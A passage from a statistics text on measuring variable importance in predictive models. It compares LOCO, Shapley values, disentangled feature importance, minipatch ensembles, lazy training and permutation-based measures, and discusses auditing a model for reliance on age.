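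Verdinelli and Wasserman also sketch a compromise that gives more weight to smaller models that predict well and whose covariates are only weakly related to X. In two examples, this weighting brought the Shapley value closer to decorrelated LOCO. They think standard Shapley values may be useful in computer experiments, where the user controls the distribution of the inputs, but do not recommend them for general use.

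### Disentangled Feature Importance

Du and colleagues propose Disentangled Feature Importance (DFI) for describing which covariates carry the predictive signal. It has three steps:

1. Transform the covariates into independent variables, called latent variables.
2. Compute the LOCO importance of each latent variable, where correlation can no longer distort it.
3. Pass this importance back to the original covariates, according to how strongly each one changes with each latent variable.

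Let S_l(z) be the average value of covariate l when the latent variables equal z, and let η(Z) be the best prediction of Y from the latent variables Z₁, …, Z_d. The DFI of covariate l is

Σⱼ E[Var(η(Z) | all latent variables except Zⱼ) · (∂S_l/∂zⱼ)²].

For normal covariates and a linear outcome, a standard choice of transformation multiplies the covariates by the inverse square root of their correlation matrix. With two covariates and ρ = 0.9, each covariate is then 0.847 times one latent variable plus 0.531 times the other. If Y = X + ε, the latent variables have importances 0.847² = 0.718 and 0.531² = 0.282. X receives

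0.718 × 0.718 + 0.282 × 0.282 = 0.595,

and the other covariate receives the remaining 0.405. These are exactly the Shapley values. The two measures always agree for a linear outcome and two standardised normal covariates, though not necessarily with more covariates.

| Measure, at correlation 0.9 | Y = X + ε: X | Y = X + ε: Z | Y = X + Z + ε: each |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOCO | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Normalised or decorrelated LOCO | 1 | 0 | 1 |
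| Shapley importance | 0.595 | 0.405 | 1.9 |
| DFI, transformation above | 0.595 | 0.405 | 1.9 |

DFI depends on the transformation. Suppose that X and Z are identical and Y = X + Z + ε, so the full regression has variance 4. In one of Du and colleagues' examples, the first latent variable is X and the second is unrelated noise, which gives both covariates a DFI of 4. Under the transformation above, each covariate's DFI approaches 2 as the correlation approaches 1. DFI values therefore do not always sum to a fixed total. Du and colleagues acknowledge that changing the transformation changes the target, and advise analysts to report their choice.

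A simulation compared the measures on 2,000 cases with ten covariates, using random forests. When Y = 5X₁ + ε and X₁ had a correlation of 0.8 with X₂, the LOCO value of X₁ fell, as expected, since its population value is 25 × (1 − 0.8²) = 9. Normalised LOCO also fell, but its population value is 25 at any correlation, so the forest must have caused the fall. Decorrelated LOCO, Shapley importance and DFI all gave X₁ a value of at least 16, but Shapley importance and DFI also assigned some importance to X₂.

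Another simulation used the same outcome, with X₂ equal to 3X₁² plus noise. Because X₂ depends on the size of X₁ but not its sign, it does not improve prediction under squared error in any model, with or without X₁, so its population Shapley importance is zero. DFI and Shapley both gave X₂ positive importance, which Du and colleagues count in favour of both methods. The Shapley estimate must be an error, and the DFI importance seems to come from the transformation.

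DFI avoids refitting reduced models, and in the simulations it was much faster than decorrelated LOCO and Shapley importance. Its 90% intervals for irrelevant covariates had coverage between 90% and 100%. The transformation is difficult to estimate with many covariates and few cases.

Du and colleagues also applied DFI to the HIV-1 antibody data, with 832 features in 14 groups. The highest-scoring groups were the sites that vary together with the VRC01 binding sites, the sites linked to VRC01-specific sugar attachment, and the binding sites themselves. These groups are correlated, and their high scores mean that the signal for resistance appears in all three. A researcher would still need LOCO to find out whether the binding sites improve predictions that already use the other 13 groups.

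## Reducing the cost of refitting

LOCO takes one full fit, plus one reduced fit for each covariate or group. With 50 covariates and five-fold cross-fitting, that is 5 × 51 = 255 fits. Tuning multiplies this number. The figures in the table are for an analyst who tries ten settings and compares them by five-fold cross-validation, which adds 50 fits for each model tuned.

| Procedure with 50 covariates | Single split | Five folds |
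|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 51 | 255 |
| Tune the full model and reuse its settings | 101 | 505 |
| Tune every model | 2,601 | 13,005 |

Some ways to reduce computation leave the estimate unchanged. The analyst can run the fits in parallel, or examine only the covariates that matter for a decision. In least-squares regression, a formula gives the coefficients of every reduced model exactly from the full fit. Starting each reduced fit from the full model's parameters (a warm start) also leaves the estimate unchanged if the fitting problem has one solution and the algorithm runs until it converges to it. Stopping early saves more time, but it can leave the reduced model worse than a complete refit would, which makes X look too important.

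Minipatch ensembles, lazy training, tabular foundation models and reusing the tuning all change the learning procedure, so they also change procedure-specific LOCO. They can still estimate ψ if the new procedure's predictions approach both conditional means.

Keeping the full model and setting X to its average also changes the population quantity. In the running example with correlation 0.9, the full regression's prediction would change from X + Z to Z. Its error would be 2, instead of the 1.19 from refitting without X, and the importance of X would appear to be 1 instead of 0.19. Conditional permutation also avoids refitting, but it replaces X with random draws that preserve its relationship to Z.

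### Minipatch ensembles

Gan, Zheng and Allen proposed LOCO-MP in 2022. It obtains every reduced model from a single collection of small models, each fitted to a "minipatch", a random subset of the rows and columns of the data. Cheng and Zheng (2026), in *LOCO-AdaMP*, describe the procedure and extend it. The original version works as follows:

1. Draw a random subset of the cases and a random subset of the covariates.
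2. Fit a model to this minipatch, using any regression method.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 thousands of times. The average of all the models' predictions is the prediction of the ensemble.
4. For each case, average only the models fitted without that case. This is the full prediction.
5. For the same case, average only the models fitted without that case and without X. This is the reduced prediction.
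6. Subtract the squared error of the full prediction from that of the reduced prediction.
7. Average the differences over all the cases, and use their standard deviation to attach an interval.

The analyst fits no models after step 3 and uses every case for both training and evaluation. In simulations by Cheng and Zheng with 200 cases and 50 covariates, each minipatch contained 69 cases and 15 covariates, and the LOCO-MP ensemble had 18,000 models. On average, about 11,800 of these models excluded a given case, and about 8,250 of those also excluded a given covariate.

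Once the ensemble exists, the interval requires no further model fitting, but building the ensemble can take a long time. Kernel ridge regression, a flexible penalised method, takes time roughly proportional to the cube of the number of cases. With this method, fitting 18,000 minipatches of 69 cases takes about as long as 740 fits to all 200 cases. Five-fold cross-fitting takes about as long as 130 full fits with 50 covariates, and 1,280 with 500. Minipatches therefore save time mainly when there are many covariates.

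### What the minipatch interval covers

The LOCO-MP interval is for the importance of X to the minipatch ensemble trained on all the data. This importance is a form of procedure-specific LOCO and can be far from ψ because most of the small models do not contain X.

Suppose that the covariates are independent, their effects add up, and each small model is accurate for the covariates it contains. If a minipatch includes X with probability q, the ensemble captures only a share q of the effect of X. The missing share adds (1 − q)²ψ to its error. Without X, the ensemble misses the whole effect, which adds ψ. The importance of X is therefore

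(1 − (1 − q)²)ψ.

With 15 of 50 covariates in each minipatch, q is 0.3 and the importance is 0.51ψ. Cheng and Zheng also simulated 500 covariates with 24 in each minipatch, where the importance would be 0.09ψ.

Correlation can make the importance too high instead. Suppose X has an exact copy among the other covariates, so that ψ = 0, and q is again 0.3 for both. The models without X capture 30% of the effect on average, through the copy. The whole ensemble captures 51%, the share of minipatches that contain X or its copy. The missing shares are 0.7 and 0.49, and their squares are 0.49 and 0.24, so the importance of X is 0.49 − 0.24 = 0.25 times the variance of the effect. The copy has the same importance. An interval above zero shows that X helps this ensemble, but it is not evidence against conditional mean independence.

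The 95% coverage is an average over training sets, and each training set has its own target. The coverage also requires stability, meaning that replacing one training case changes the predictions very little. Otherwise, the errors of different cases depend on each other too strongly for the usual standard error to be valid. Averaging the small models' predictions helps because each case influences only some of the models.

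The maximum minipatch size depends on the learning method. With bounded data and a sufficient penalty, ridge regression and kernel ridge regression are so stable that a minipatch can contain any fixed fraction of the cases. If the analyst knows only that the predictions are bounded, the number of cases per minipatch must be small compared with √N, where N is the total number of cases. For N = 200, √N is about 14, but the simulations used 69 cases per minipatch even for decision trees. The theory also requires a bounded outcome, a large number of minipatches and enough variation in the error differences. The last condition is a problem for irrelevant covariates, whose error differences have little variance.

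### Sampling promising covariates more often

Sampling all covariates equally wastes many models when few covariates matter. If 5 of 500 covariates are relevant and each minipatch contains 24, about 78% of the minipatches contain no relevant covariate. LOCO-AdaMP, Cheng and Zheng's extension, therefore samples the covariates in several rounds, starting with equal probabilities. After each round, the analyst computes the LOCO scores and makes the new probabilities roughly proportional to them, up to a cap. The cap ensures that each covariate is left out of some minipatches, so a reduced prediction is always available.

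Cheng and Zheng used five rounds, with 2,000 minipatches in each of the first four and 10,000 in the last, and a cap of 0.9. Only the last round supplies the final predictions and intervals. They simulated 200 cases with 50 or 500 covariates, five of them relevant, and compared LOCO-AdaMP with LOCO-MP and with a single split that trained on 50% or 75% of the cases. LOCO-AdaMP had the lowest prediction error in every setting. In many settings it also predicted better than the same kind of base learner trained on all the data without minipatches.

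The method detected weak effects more often than the other methods, but this does not show that it has greater power to test ψ = 0, because each method has its own target. When the fifth covariate had no effect, the method's 10% test rejected less than 10% of the time. In further simulations with up to 2,000 cases, its 90% intervals usually had the intended coverage. The few exceptions may come from error in calculating the true target.

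The reduced ensemble in LOCO-AdaMP keeps the sampling probabilities learned with X present. If the analyst repeated all five rounds without X, covariates correlated with X would probably receive higher probabilities and replace more of X's contribution. Cheng and Zheng prefer to keep the probabilities fixed because they want to explain the trained ensemble. The clinic would need to repeat the rounds, since without the blood test it would train a new model on the other covariates.

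The theory gives little support for the interval at these sample sizes, because it requires N to be large compared with m^(8(T − 1)), where m is the number of covariates per minipatch and T is the number of rounds. With m = 15 and T = 5, this is 15³², or more than 10³⁷. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may work without it, but the evidence for samples of a few hundred cases comes from the simulations.

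Cheng and Zheng also predicted the cognition scores of 507 people from the expression of 86 genes in brain tissue. Over ten random splits, LOCO-AdaMP had a test error 20% to 30% lower than LOCO-MP and the single-split versions. It selected the same two genes in all ten splits and a third gene in one. The single-split methods selected no gene in five or more splits. This consistency is weaker evidence than the same result in ten separate studies would be, because any two training sets share about 70% of their cases.

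### Selecting covariates without intervals

*Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch Sampling* introduced this sampling scheme under the name LAMPS. LAMPS selects each covariate whose final sampling probability exceeds half the cap, and it provides no intervals or p-values. The cap was 0.8 in most of the experiments, so the threshold was 0.4. When each minipatch contains 12% of the covariates and 40% of the cases, the paper's rule gives 5,788 minipatches per round. LAMPS stops after five rounds, or earlier if the prediction error no longer falls significantly.

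For independent covariates with additive effects, the paper proves that LAMPS selects exactly the relevant ones if the small models are accurate enough and the settings are suitable. The number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the ratio of the total number of covariates to the number in a minipatch. Pure interactions are harder to find because the signal appears only when both covariates are in the same minipatch. If each minipatch samples 12% of the covariates, a given pair appears together in 1.4% of the first round's minipatches.

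In linear simulations with 200 cases, 500 covariates and ten relevant ones, LAMPS selected covariates more accurately than the lasso, the elastic net and stability selection when the relevant covariates were moderately or strongly correlated with each other. When relevant covariates were also correlated with irrelevant ones, all the methods did worse, but LAMPS was still among the best. Each setting had only ten simulated data sets. In another simulation, with one relevant covariate and one irrelevant covariate correlated with it, the irrelevant one eventually fell below the threshold when the correlation was at most 0.7.

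The paper also used LAMPS to look for genes related to riboflavin (vitamin B2) production in 71 bacterial samples with 4,088 genes. Two of the genes that earlier studies often report have a correlation of 0.978. LAMPS selected both and one other gene. The lasso and the elastic net with cross-validation also found these three, but selected 41 and 73 genes in total. Nobody knows the full set of relevant genes, so the shorter list is not necessarily more accurate.

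### Lazy training for neural networks

Removing one covariate from a neural network often requires only small changes to its weights. Lazy training estimates these changes without training the network again. Gao and colleagues used it to measure variable importance in 2022, mainly for regression. Singh, Pennella and colleagues (2026), in *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification*, extend it to yes-or-no outcomes. Their procedure has five steps:

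1. Train the full network on the training cases. Call its weights θ and its output h(θ).
2. Replace X with its average in every case, so that it carries no information.
3. Approximate the effect of changing the weights by an amount w as h(θ + w) ≈ h(θ) + ∇h(θ)·w. The gradient ∇h(θ) lists how quickly the output changes with each weight.
4. Find the w that best predicts the outcome, with a penalty λ on large changes. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is a logistic regression with a ridge penalty.
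5. Add w to the weights, and compare the errors of the full and updated networks on the test cases.

The calculation in step 4 has a single best solution, which standard algorithms can find without the difficulties of training a network.

In the running example, a larger penalty makes lazy training overestimate the importance of X more. With X set to its average of zero, the full regression predicts Z, and the coefficient on Z has to rise by 0.9 to reach the correct reduced regression. If step 4 minimises the expected squared error plus λw², the coefficient rises by w = 0.9/(1 + λ). Without a penalty, lazy training gives the correct importance of 0.19. The estimate is 0.20 with λ = 0.1 and 0.39 with λ = 1, and it approaches 1 as λ grows, which is the value from setting X to its average without retraining. But in a nonlinear network, too small a penalty can also cause errors, because the weights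 may move so far that the linear approximation fails.

Singh and colleagues simulated 5,000 cases with ten independent covariates, nine of them relevant, and used a network with two hidden layers of 50 units. At the 5% level, the test detected every relevant covariate in every data set when the effects were linear, and at least 96% of the time when they were nonlinear. It wrongly identified the irrelevant covariate as relevant 5.9% of the time with linear effects and 4.7% with nonlinear ones. An implementation of Dai and colleagues' test had power between 74% and 98% for the linear effects and between 2% and 85% for the nonlinear ones, and took about four to five times as long.

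Independent covariates are an easy case for lazy training because the remaining covariates carry little information about X and so can't replace it in the prediction. The test also divides a paired difference by its standard error, and null degeneracy makes the normal approximation for this ratio unreliable when X is irrelevant. A rejection rate near 5% for one independent covariate does not guarantee the same rate for an irrelevant covariate that is correlated with relevant ones.

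Singh and colleagues ran a comparison with actual retraining on images of the handwritten digits 8 and 9. They removed parts of each image and measured the rise in prediction error, using the negative log-likelihood.

| Part removed | Retraining | Lazy training | Average substituted, no update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | 0.075 | 0.129 | 1.050 |
| Most important of 16 squares | 0.029 | 0.031 | 0.12 |

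Lazy training's importance estimate was close to that from retraining for the small square but 72% too high for the bottom half. Removing the bottom half requires a larger change in the weights. The paper gives two incompatible results for the top half, an importance of 0.0338 with a p-value below 0.001 and an importance of 0.0046 with a p-value of about 0.39.

The final lazy fit took 4 to 5 seconds for each part, compared with 11 to 25 seconds for retraining. These times exclude the 30 fits needed to choose the penalty. If each took as long as the final fit, the whole procedure would take about 140 seconds per part, longer than retraining. Singh and colleagues expect warm starts and other algorithms to make choosing the penalty faster.

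Their theory requires the number of weights to be small compared with √n/log n, where n is the number of cases. For 5,000 cases, √n/log n is about 8, and the simulated network had more than 3,000 weights. The condition concerns growth rates and sets no exact limit, but it clearly does not describe networks of this size. The theory also requires the network's gradients to vary mainly in a limited number of directions, and a check on simulated data supported this assumption.

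### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model predicts new cases from labelled ones supplied as context, using weights trained in advance. To remove X, the analyst deletes its column from both the context and the new cases and leaves the weights unchanged.

These models need no tuning for each data set, so settings chosen for the full model cannot make the reduced model less accurate. Prediction still takes time, because each column deletion changes the context and requires a new calculation. To limit computation in the simulation study described earlier, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen reduced the number of models that TabPFN-3 averages from eight to four. With 200 cases and 50 covariates, they also skipped 20 of the 30 irrelevant covariates, which they could do only because they knew which ones were irrelevant.

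The study covered three levels of correlation and four kinds of outcome: linear effects, effects that begin above a threshold, a mixture of curves, and products of covariates. The signal had four times the variance of the noise. In each setting, 60% of the covariates were irrelevant and independent of the rest. The others included pairs that affected the outcome through their average, and pairs in which one covariate was relevant and the other was only a proxy for it. Covariates were correlated only within these pairs.

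Yasenov and Adams-Cohen calculated the exact ψ of every covariate and simulated 50 data sets per setting, with 2,000 new cases for evaluation. The next table shows how closely the LOCO ranking matched the true ranking (1 is a perfect match) and how much of the estimated importance went to covariates with ψ = 0. The rankings exclude the independent irrelevant covariates.

| Learning method | Rank correlation, linear | Rank correlation, products | Misplaced importance, linear | Misplaced importance, products |
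|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 6% | 21% |
| TabICLv2 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 6% | 22% |
| XGBoost | 0.88 | 0.65 | 17% | 36% |
| LightGBM | 0.90 | 0.68 | 14% | 35% |
| CatBoost | 0.90 | 0.71 | 15% | 29% |
| Elastic net | 0.93 | −0.08 | 1% | 52% |

The foundation models misplaced less importance than the three boosted-tree methods (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost). The elastic net misplaced the least importance for linear outcomes but more than half of the importance for products. Its rank correlation for products leaves out nearly half of the data sets because their estimates did not vary enough to produce a ranking.

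Reusing the full model's settings may explain part of the boosted trees' disadvantage, but Yasenov and Adams-Cohen did not measure how much. Much of the difference is more likely due to the trees' lower prediction accuracy. For products, the boosted trees' avoidable prediction error was 40% to 55% of the outcome's variance, compared with 22% and 27% for the foundation models.

All the covariates were normally distributed and no training set had more than 1,000 cases, so the results may not carry over to large datasets or to categorical or missing data.

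### Very large models

Refitting is hardest to replace for very large neural networks. A minipatch ensemble would require thousands of training runs, and lazy training has so far been justified only for fully connected networks with few weights relative to the number of cases. Singh and colleagues leave transformers, convolutional networks and networks with more weights than cases to future work.

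Lazy training is also difficult with large samples, because the standard algorithm stores a matrix with one row and one column for each case. For the 500,000 participants in the UK Biobank health study, the matrix would have 250 billion entries and take up about 2 terabytes at eight bytes per entry. Singh and colleagues used a less demanding approximate algorithm in their experiments, but conclude that data sets of this size need new methods.

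## What LOCO can say about a trained model's reliance on its inputs

LOCO compares two fitted models, so it shows how much accuracy an analyst loses by training without X, but not how the original model computes its output. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, call it "algorithm reliance" because both models come from the same learning algorithm. They point out that it does not measure how much either model relies on X.

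### Two accurate models with different inputs

Let X and Z be standard normal with correlation 0.99, and let Y = X + ε, where the noise ε is independent of both and has variance 1. One analyst deploys the model f = X, and another deploys g = Z. The model f is the full regression, so its expected squared error is the noise variance, 1. The error of g is

E[(X − Z + ε)²] = 1 + 1 − 2(0.99) + 1 = 1.02.

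The models f and g are almost equally accurate, even though f ignores Z and g ignores X. Detecting f's advantage with 80% power would take about 1,250 test cases.

The reduced regression is 0.99Z, and ψ = 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199, as in the earlier table. This calculation doesn't involve f or g, so ψ is the same for both models.

Shuffling X among the cases gives each case a value X′ that is unrelated to its Y and Z. The error of f becomes

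E[(X − X′ + ε)²] = 1 + 1 + 1 = 3,

a rise of 2. The error of g does not change.

A milder change keeps the relationship between X and Z. We can write X = 0.99Z + ξ, where ξ has variance 0.0199 and is independent of Z. Redrawing X given Z replaces ξ with an independent value ξ̃ from the same distribution. The error of f becomes

E[(ξ − ξ̃ + ε)²] = 0.0199 + 0.0199 + 1 = 1.0398,

a rise of 0.0398, or twice ψ. The factor of two arises because the model loses the correct value of ξ and also receives a wrong one.

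| Quantity | X in f | X in g | Z in f | Z in g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOCO importance ψ | 0.0199 | 0.0199 | 0 | 0 |
| Rise in error after shuffling | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.98 |
| Rise in error after redrawing | 0.0398 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean squared change in output after redrawing | 0.0398 | 0 | 0 | 0.0398 |

The last column shows that even a measure based on the trained model can fail to detect the model's reliance on an input. The output of g depends only on Z, yet redrawing Z given X leaves g's error at 1.02. Given X, Z contains no further information about Y, so a redrawn Z predicts Y as well as the original. The last row shows that g's output for each case does change.

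Procedure-specific LOCO can still miss a trained model's reliance on an input. Suppose Z is an exact copy of X and the trained model is f = X. Retraining without X could produce the equally accurate model Z, so the difference in error would be zero even though the original model used only X.

LOCO can sometimes show that a particular model uses X. No model that ignores X can have a lower expected error than the reduced regression, whose error here is 1.0199. The error of f is lower than that, so f must use X. In general, a model must use X if its error exceeds that of the full regression by less than ψ. This rule requires an accurate estimate of the reduced regression's error. If the refitted model is poor, a model that ignores X may also have a lower error than the refitted model.

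Other models with similar accuracy rely on X even more than f does. For a linear model aX + bZ, the formula of Fisher and colleagues gives the rise in error from shuffling X as

2a[Cov(Y,X) − b Cov(Z,X)],

which is 2a(1 − 0.99b) in the example. The model 2X − Z has an error of 1.02, the same as g, but shuffling X raises it by 7.96. Fisher and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the range of reliance over all the models in a class that are nearly as accurate as a chosen reference model. They define reliance as the error after shuffling divided by the error before. Among linear models with an error of at most 1.02, this ratio runs from about 1 to about 8.8.

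### Permutation importance

The rise in error from shuffling X is called permutation importance, which Breiman introduced for random forests. It concerns the trained model and requires no refitting. However, it measures the model's accuracy on artificial data in which X is unrelated to the other inputs. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model whose inputs include sex and pregnancy status. Shuffling pregnancy status would test the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

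A flexible model can behave very differently on cases far from its training data. Hooker and Mentch trained random forests on 200 cases with Y = X₁ plus a little noise, where the irrelevant X₂ had a correlation of 0.9 with X₁. The forest's predictions depended almost entirely on X₁ near the data, but also changed with X₂ farther away. When X₁ is high and X₂ is low, a tree has no similar training cases, so it may average cases where both are high or cases where both are low. Changing X₂ can therefore change the prediction a lot, which makes X₂ look important.

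Another simulation used ten inputs, two of which had a correlation of 0.9. In random forests and neural networks, these two ranked above three other inputs with the same coefficient, and often above one whose coefficient was 20% larger. The ranking was correct for linear regression, because its predictions follow the same straight line outside the data as inside.

Linear models with interactions can also fail. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, fitted a linear regression with all pairwise interactions to Boston house prices. Shuffling a zoning variable raised the squared error by about 220, and shuffling the crime rate by about 95. The variance of the prices was only 84, so predicting the average price for every house would have been far more accurate than the model with the zoning variable shuffled. When they preserved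 the relationships between the inputs, the increases fell to 0.72 and 0.65. Extrapolation affected their random forest much less.

Permutation importance is also hard to relate to ψ. Suppose the model is exactly the full regression. Let ψ₀ be decorrelated LOCO, and let μ₀(Z) be the average prediction at Z over all values of X, as in the discussion of correlated covariates. Permutation importance is then

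ψ + ψ₀ + E[(μ(Z) − μ₀(Z))²].

Borgonovo and colleagues state that permutation importance equals 2ψ₀. That is true if the effects of X and Z are additive, but not in general. For Y = X²Z + ε with a correlation of 0.9 between X and Z, the three terms are 1.9, 2 and 6.6, so permutation importance is 10.5, while 2ψ₀ is 4.

An irrelevant input can have positive permutation importance even without extrapolation. Let Y = Z + ε, let X have a correlation of 0.9 with Z, and suppose the fitted model is 0.1X + 0.9Z. Its error is only 0.002 above the minimum, but shuffling X raises the error by 0.018. A larger test sample would estimate this increase more precisely but would not shrink it to zero. Chamma, Engemann and Thirion derive the general result for linear models in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* and count such positive importance as a false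 detection. The detection is false for the population, where ψ = 0, but correct for the fitted model, which does use X.

### Conditional feature importance

Conditional feature importance replaces shuffling with redrawing. The version of Chamma and colleagues works as follows:

1. Train the full model, and keep it fixed from then on.
2. Train a second model to predict X from Z, for example a random forest.
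3. For each test case, split X into this prediction and a residual.
4. Shuffle the residuals among the test cases and add them to the predictions, which gives a new X for each case.
5. Calculate how much the full model's error rises when the new X replaces the old one.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 several times and average the results.

Step 4 assumes that the residual's distribution does not depend on Z. This assumption fails if, for example, X varies more among older patients. It also fails for a yes-or-no input, since adding a shuffled residual could produce a value such as 0.3. For such an input, the analyst can estimate the probability of a "yes" given Z and use that probability to draw new values.

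A short calculation shows what the measure depends on. Let h be any trained model and X̃ a correctly redrawn X. The average of h(X̃,Z)² equals that of h(X,Z)², so these terms cancel, as do the terms in Y². Only the products with Y remain, and the rise in squared error is

2E[Y h(X,Z)] − 2E[Y h(X̃,Z)] = 2E[Cov(μ(X,Z), h(X,Z) | Z)].

The covariance is zero if the model's output does not vary with X at a fixed Z, or if the full regression does not, in which case ψ = 0. A nonzero conditional feature importance therefore shows that the model uses X and that X carries information about the mean of Y beyond what Z contains. A value of zero does not show which condition fails, and both may hold, as when μ = X and h = X², with X standard normal and independent of Z. The value is negative if the model uses X in the wrong direction.

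If h is the full regression, the covariance is the variance of μ(X,Z) given Z, and the rise in error is 2ψ. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) uses this to estimate ψ without refitting, by redrawing X several times for each case and averaging the model's predictions before calculating the error. With K redraws, the rise in error approaches (1 + 1/K)ψ as the data grow, so multiplying it by K/(K + 1) gives an estimate of ψ. Many redraws make this estimate slightly better, but a single redraw works better for identifying irrelevant inputs.

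They also prove a property they call double robustness. If X and Y are independent given Z, then under regularity conditions the estimated importance of X approaches zero when the redraw is accurate, even if the model is poor. It also approaches zero when the model's output stops depending on X as the training data grow, even if the redraw is poor.

LOCO lacks this protection because the estimation errors of its two models need not cancel. In a linear regression with n training cases, each extra coefficient adds roughly the noise variance divided by n to the expected error. With 1,000 training cases and noise variance 1, the LOCO estimate for an irrelevant covariate is about 0.001 too low on average. For conditional feature importance, the coefficient on X and the redraw each have an error of order 1/√n. The bias contains the square of the product of these two errors, so it is of order 1/n²,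 or about one millionth for 1,000 training cases, ignoring constants.

If the model keeps using an irrelevant input, as g does with Z, the second half of double robustness fails and the redraw has to be accurate. In the Boston data, a different way of redrawing gave the zoning variable an importance of 54 instead of 0.72. The method is therefore most attractive when X is easy to predict from Z but Y is hard to predict.

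Null degeneracy is again a problem when testing whether the importance is zero, and the z-test of Chamma and colleagues does not address it. Reyero Lobo and colleagues suggest a Wilcoxon test that compares each case's error before and after redrawing. Its type I error exceeds the chosen level by at most the total variation distance between the estimated and true distributions of X given Z. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event.

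The simulations support redrawing over shuffling. Chamma and colleagues used neural networks with 300 cases and 100 covariates in ten correlated blocks. As the correlation within blocks rose to 0.8, the test based on shuffling rejected true null hypotheses too often, while the test based on redrawing stayed at the intended level. The two tests ranked the covariates almost equally well. In a linear simulation by Reyero Lobo and colleagues, also with 100 covariates, a test with one redraw had the highest power. LOCO with separate halves had little power and rejected true null hypotheses more than 5% of the time. Both studies used normally distributed covariates, which makes X easy to redraw.

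### Semi-knockoffs

The Wilcoxon test above needs test cases that played no part in training. A model usually predicts its own training cases better with their real X than with a redrawn one, even if X is irrelevant. Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial (2026), in *Semi-knockoffs*, avoid this by comparing two artificial versions of X, so the analyst can train and test on the same cases:

1. Take any trained model and keep it fixed.
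2. Regress X on Z, and separately regress X on Z and Y together.
3. Shuffle the residuals of the first regression and add them to its predictions. This gives a version of X that does not use the outcome.
4. Do the same with the second regression and an independent shuffle, which gives a version that does use the outcome.
5. Calculate the model's error for every case with each version.
6. Apply a paired sign test or Wilcoxon test to the two sets of errors.

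If X and Y are independent given Z, adding Y to the regression changes nothing, so the two versions of X have the same distribution and are equally likely to give the larger error. Otherwise, the version that uses Y may be closer to the real X and give smaller errors. In the example with correlation 0.99, the expected error of f is 1.0398 without Y and 1 with it.

The null hypothesis concerns the data. The model serves only as a score, but the choice of model affects the test's power. The model g ignores X, so the two errors are equal in every case and the test can never reject, even though ψ is positive. A failure to reject may therefore come from the model, the data or a small sample. A rejection also does not establish that ψ is positive, because the null hypothesis is conditional independence.

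Type I error control is exact at any sample size if the analyst knows both conditional means of X, but an analyst who knew them could compare them directly without a test. In practice the analyst has to estimate them, which weakens the theory. For regressions with a ridge-type penalty, *Semi-knockoffs* proves that including an irrelevant input changes the coefficients by an amount of order 1/√n, so the distributions of the two errors become similar as the sample grows. The test also requires the estimated error differences to have the same signs as the exact ones, which the paper conjectures and supports with simulations.

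The test can miss Y's dependence on X because it uses only the mean of X given Z and Y. Suppose Y = X² + ε, with X and Z independent standard normal variables. A high Y suggests that X is far from zero but doesn't indicate its sign, so the mean of X given Z and Y is always zero. Both versions of X are then shuffled copies of the original, and the test has no power even though ψ = 2. The generalised covariance measure fails in the same example. Drawing from the full distribution of X given Z and Y would avoid this problem but is harder.

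In the main simulations, with 300 cases and 50 covariates, methods that used all the data for both training and testing were noticeably more powerful than a comparable method that split the data. One of these simulations trained a neural network on data in which a single relevant covariate had a close but irrelevant proxy. Semi-knockoffs with five shuffles per case instead of one had the highest power. The paper also applied the test to breast cancer data with an artificial irrelevant input added. The test found relevant inputs while controlling the error rate for the artificial one, and it found a similar number with random forests, neural networks and boosted trees.

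### Auditing a model for a protected attribute

Suppose an employer uses a model to predict how long job applicants would stay. The law forbids discrimination by age, and an auditor wants to know whether the model uses age. Let X be age and Z the years since the applicant left school, with Y and both covariates scaled as in the example above. The LOCO importance of age is 0.0199, about 1% of the outcome's variance.

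LOCO is small here because years since leaving school is such a good proxy for age, so we can't infer from the small value that the model ignores age or is free of proxies. If the employer uses f, age determines the whole output. If the employer uses g, the model never receives age, but an applicant one unit older gets an output 0.99 higher on average.

A model can also ignore age when ψ is large. If Z were unrelated to age, ψ would be 1 even if an employer had left age out of the model to comply with the law. The value would then measure only how much accuracy the employer had given up.

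An auditor who can run the model can check directly whether it uses age by changing an applicant's age, leaving everything else the same, and comparing the outputs. Any difference shows that the model uses age. The auditor should compare outputs instead of errors, because a model can use an input without becoming more accurate, as g does with Z. Ages that fit the rest of the application are the most informative, since a response to an impossible combination may never matter in practice. Even if none of the tested changes affects the output, the model may still respond to changes that weren't tested.

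If the auditor has only the applicants' records and the model's outputs, LOCO can help after all. The auditor treats the output h(X,Z) as the outcome, and the LOCO importance of age becomes

E[Var(h(X,Z) | Z)].

The value is 0.0199 for f and 0 for g. A positive value means the output depends on age or on some input missing from the auditor's records. Zero is less conclusive, because it also occurs when Z determines age exactly.

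Fisher and colleagues faced a similar problem with COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. They trained flexible models to predict the score itself and calculated how much the accurate ones could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and possible proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors in the score. This conclusion holds only if at least one accurate model in their class relies on these attributes as much as COMPAS does, and it does not rule out a smaller influence.

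To look for proxies, the auditor can try to predict age from the other inputs. In the example, years since leaving school explain 98% of the variance in age. The auditor can then change this input to see whether the model uses it. Neither check shows whether older applicants receive different outputs overall. To find that out, the auditor has to compare the average outputs of the age groups.

Removing age and retraining would make the employer's predictions only slightly worse, but it would not make the outputs independent of age. The new model would be 0.99Z, which is almost as strongly correlated with age as the old model. LOCO for the two inputs together would be 1, but that value does not show which of them the deployed model uses.

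### When refitting is the right comparison

Without the blood test, the clinic would train a new model, so the decision to buy the test should depend on the loss after retraining, regardless of whether the current model resembles f or g. If X is the test result and Z is current blood pressure, permutation importance for f is about a hundred times that loss.

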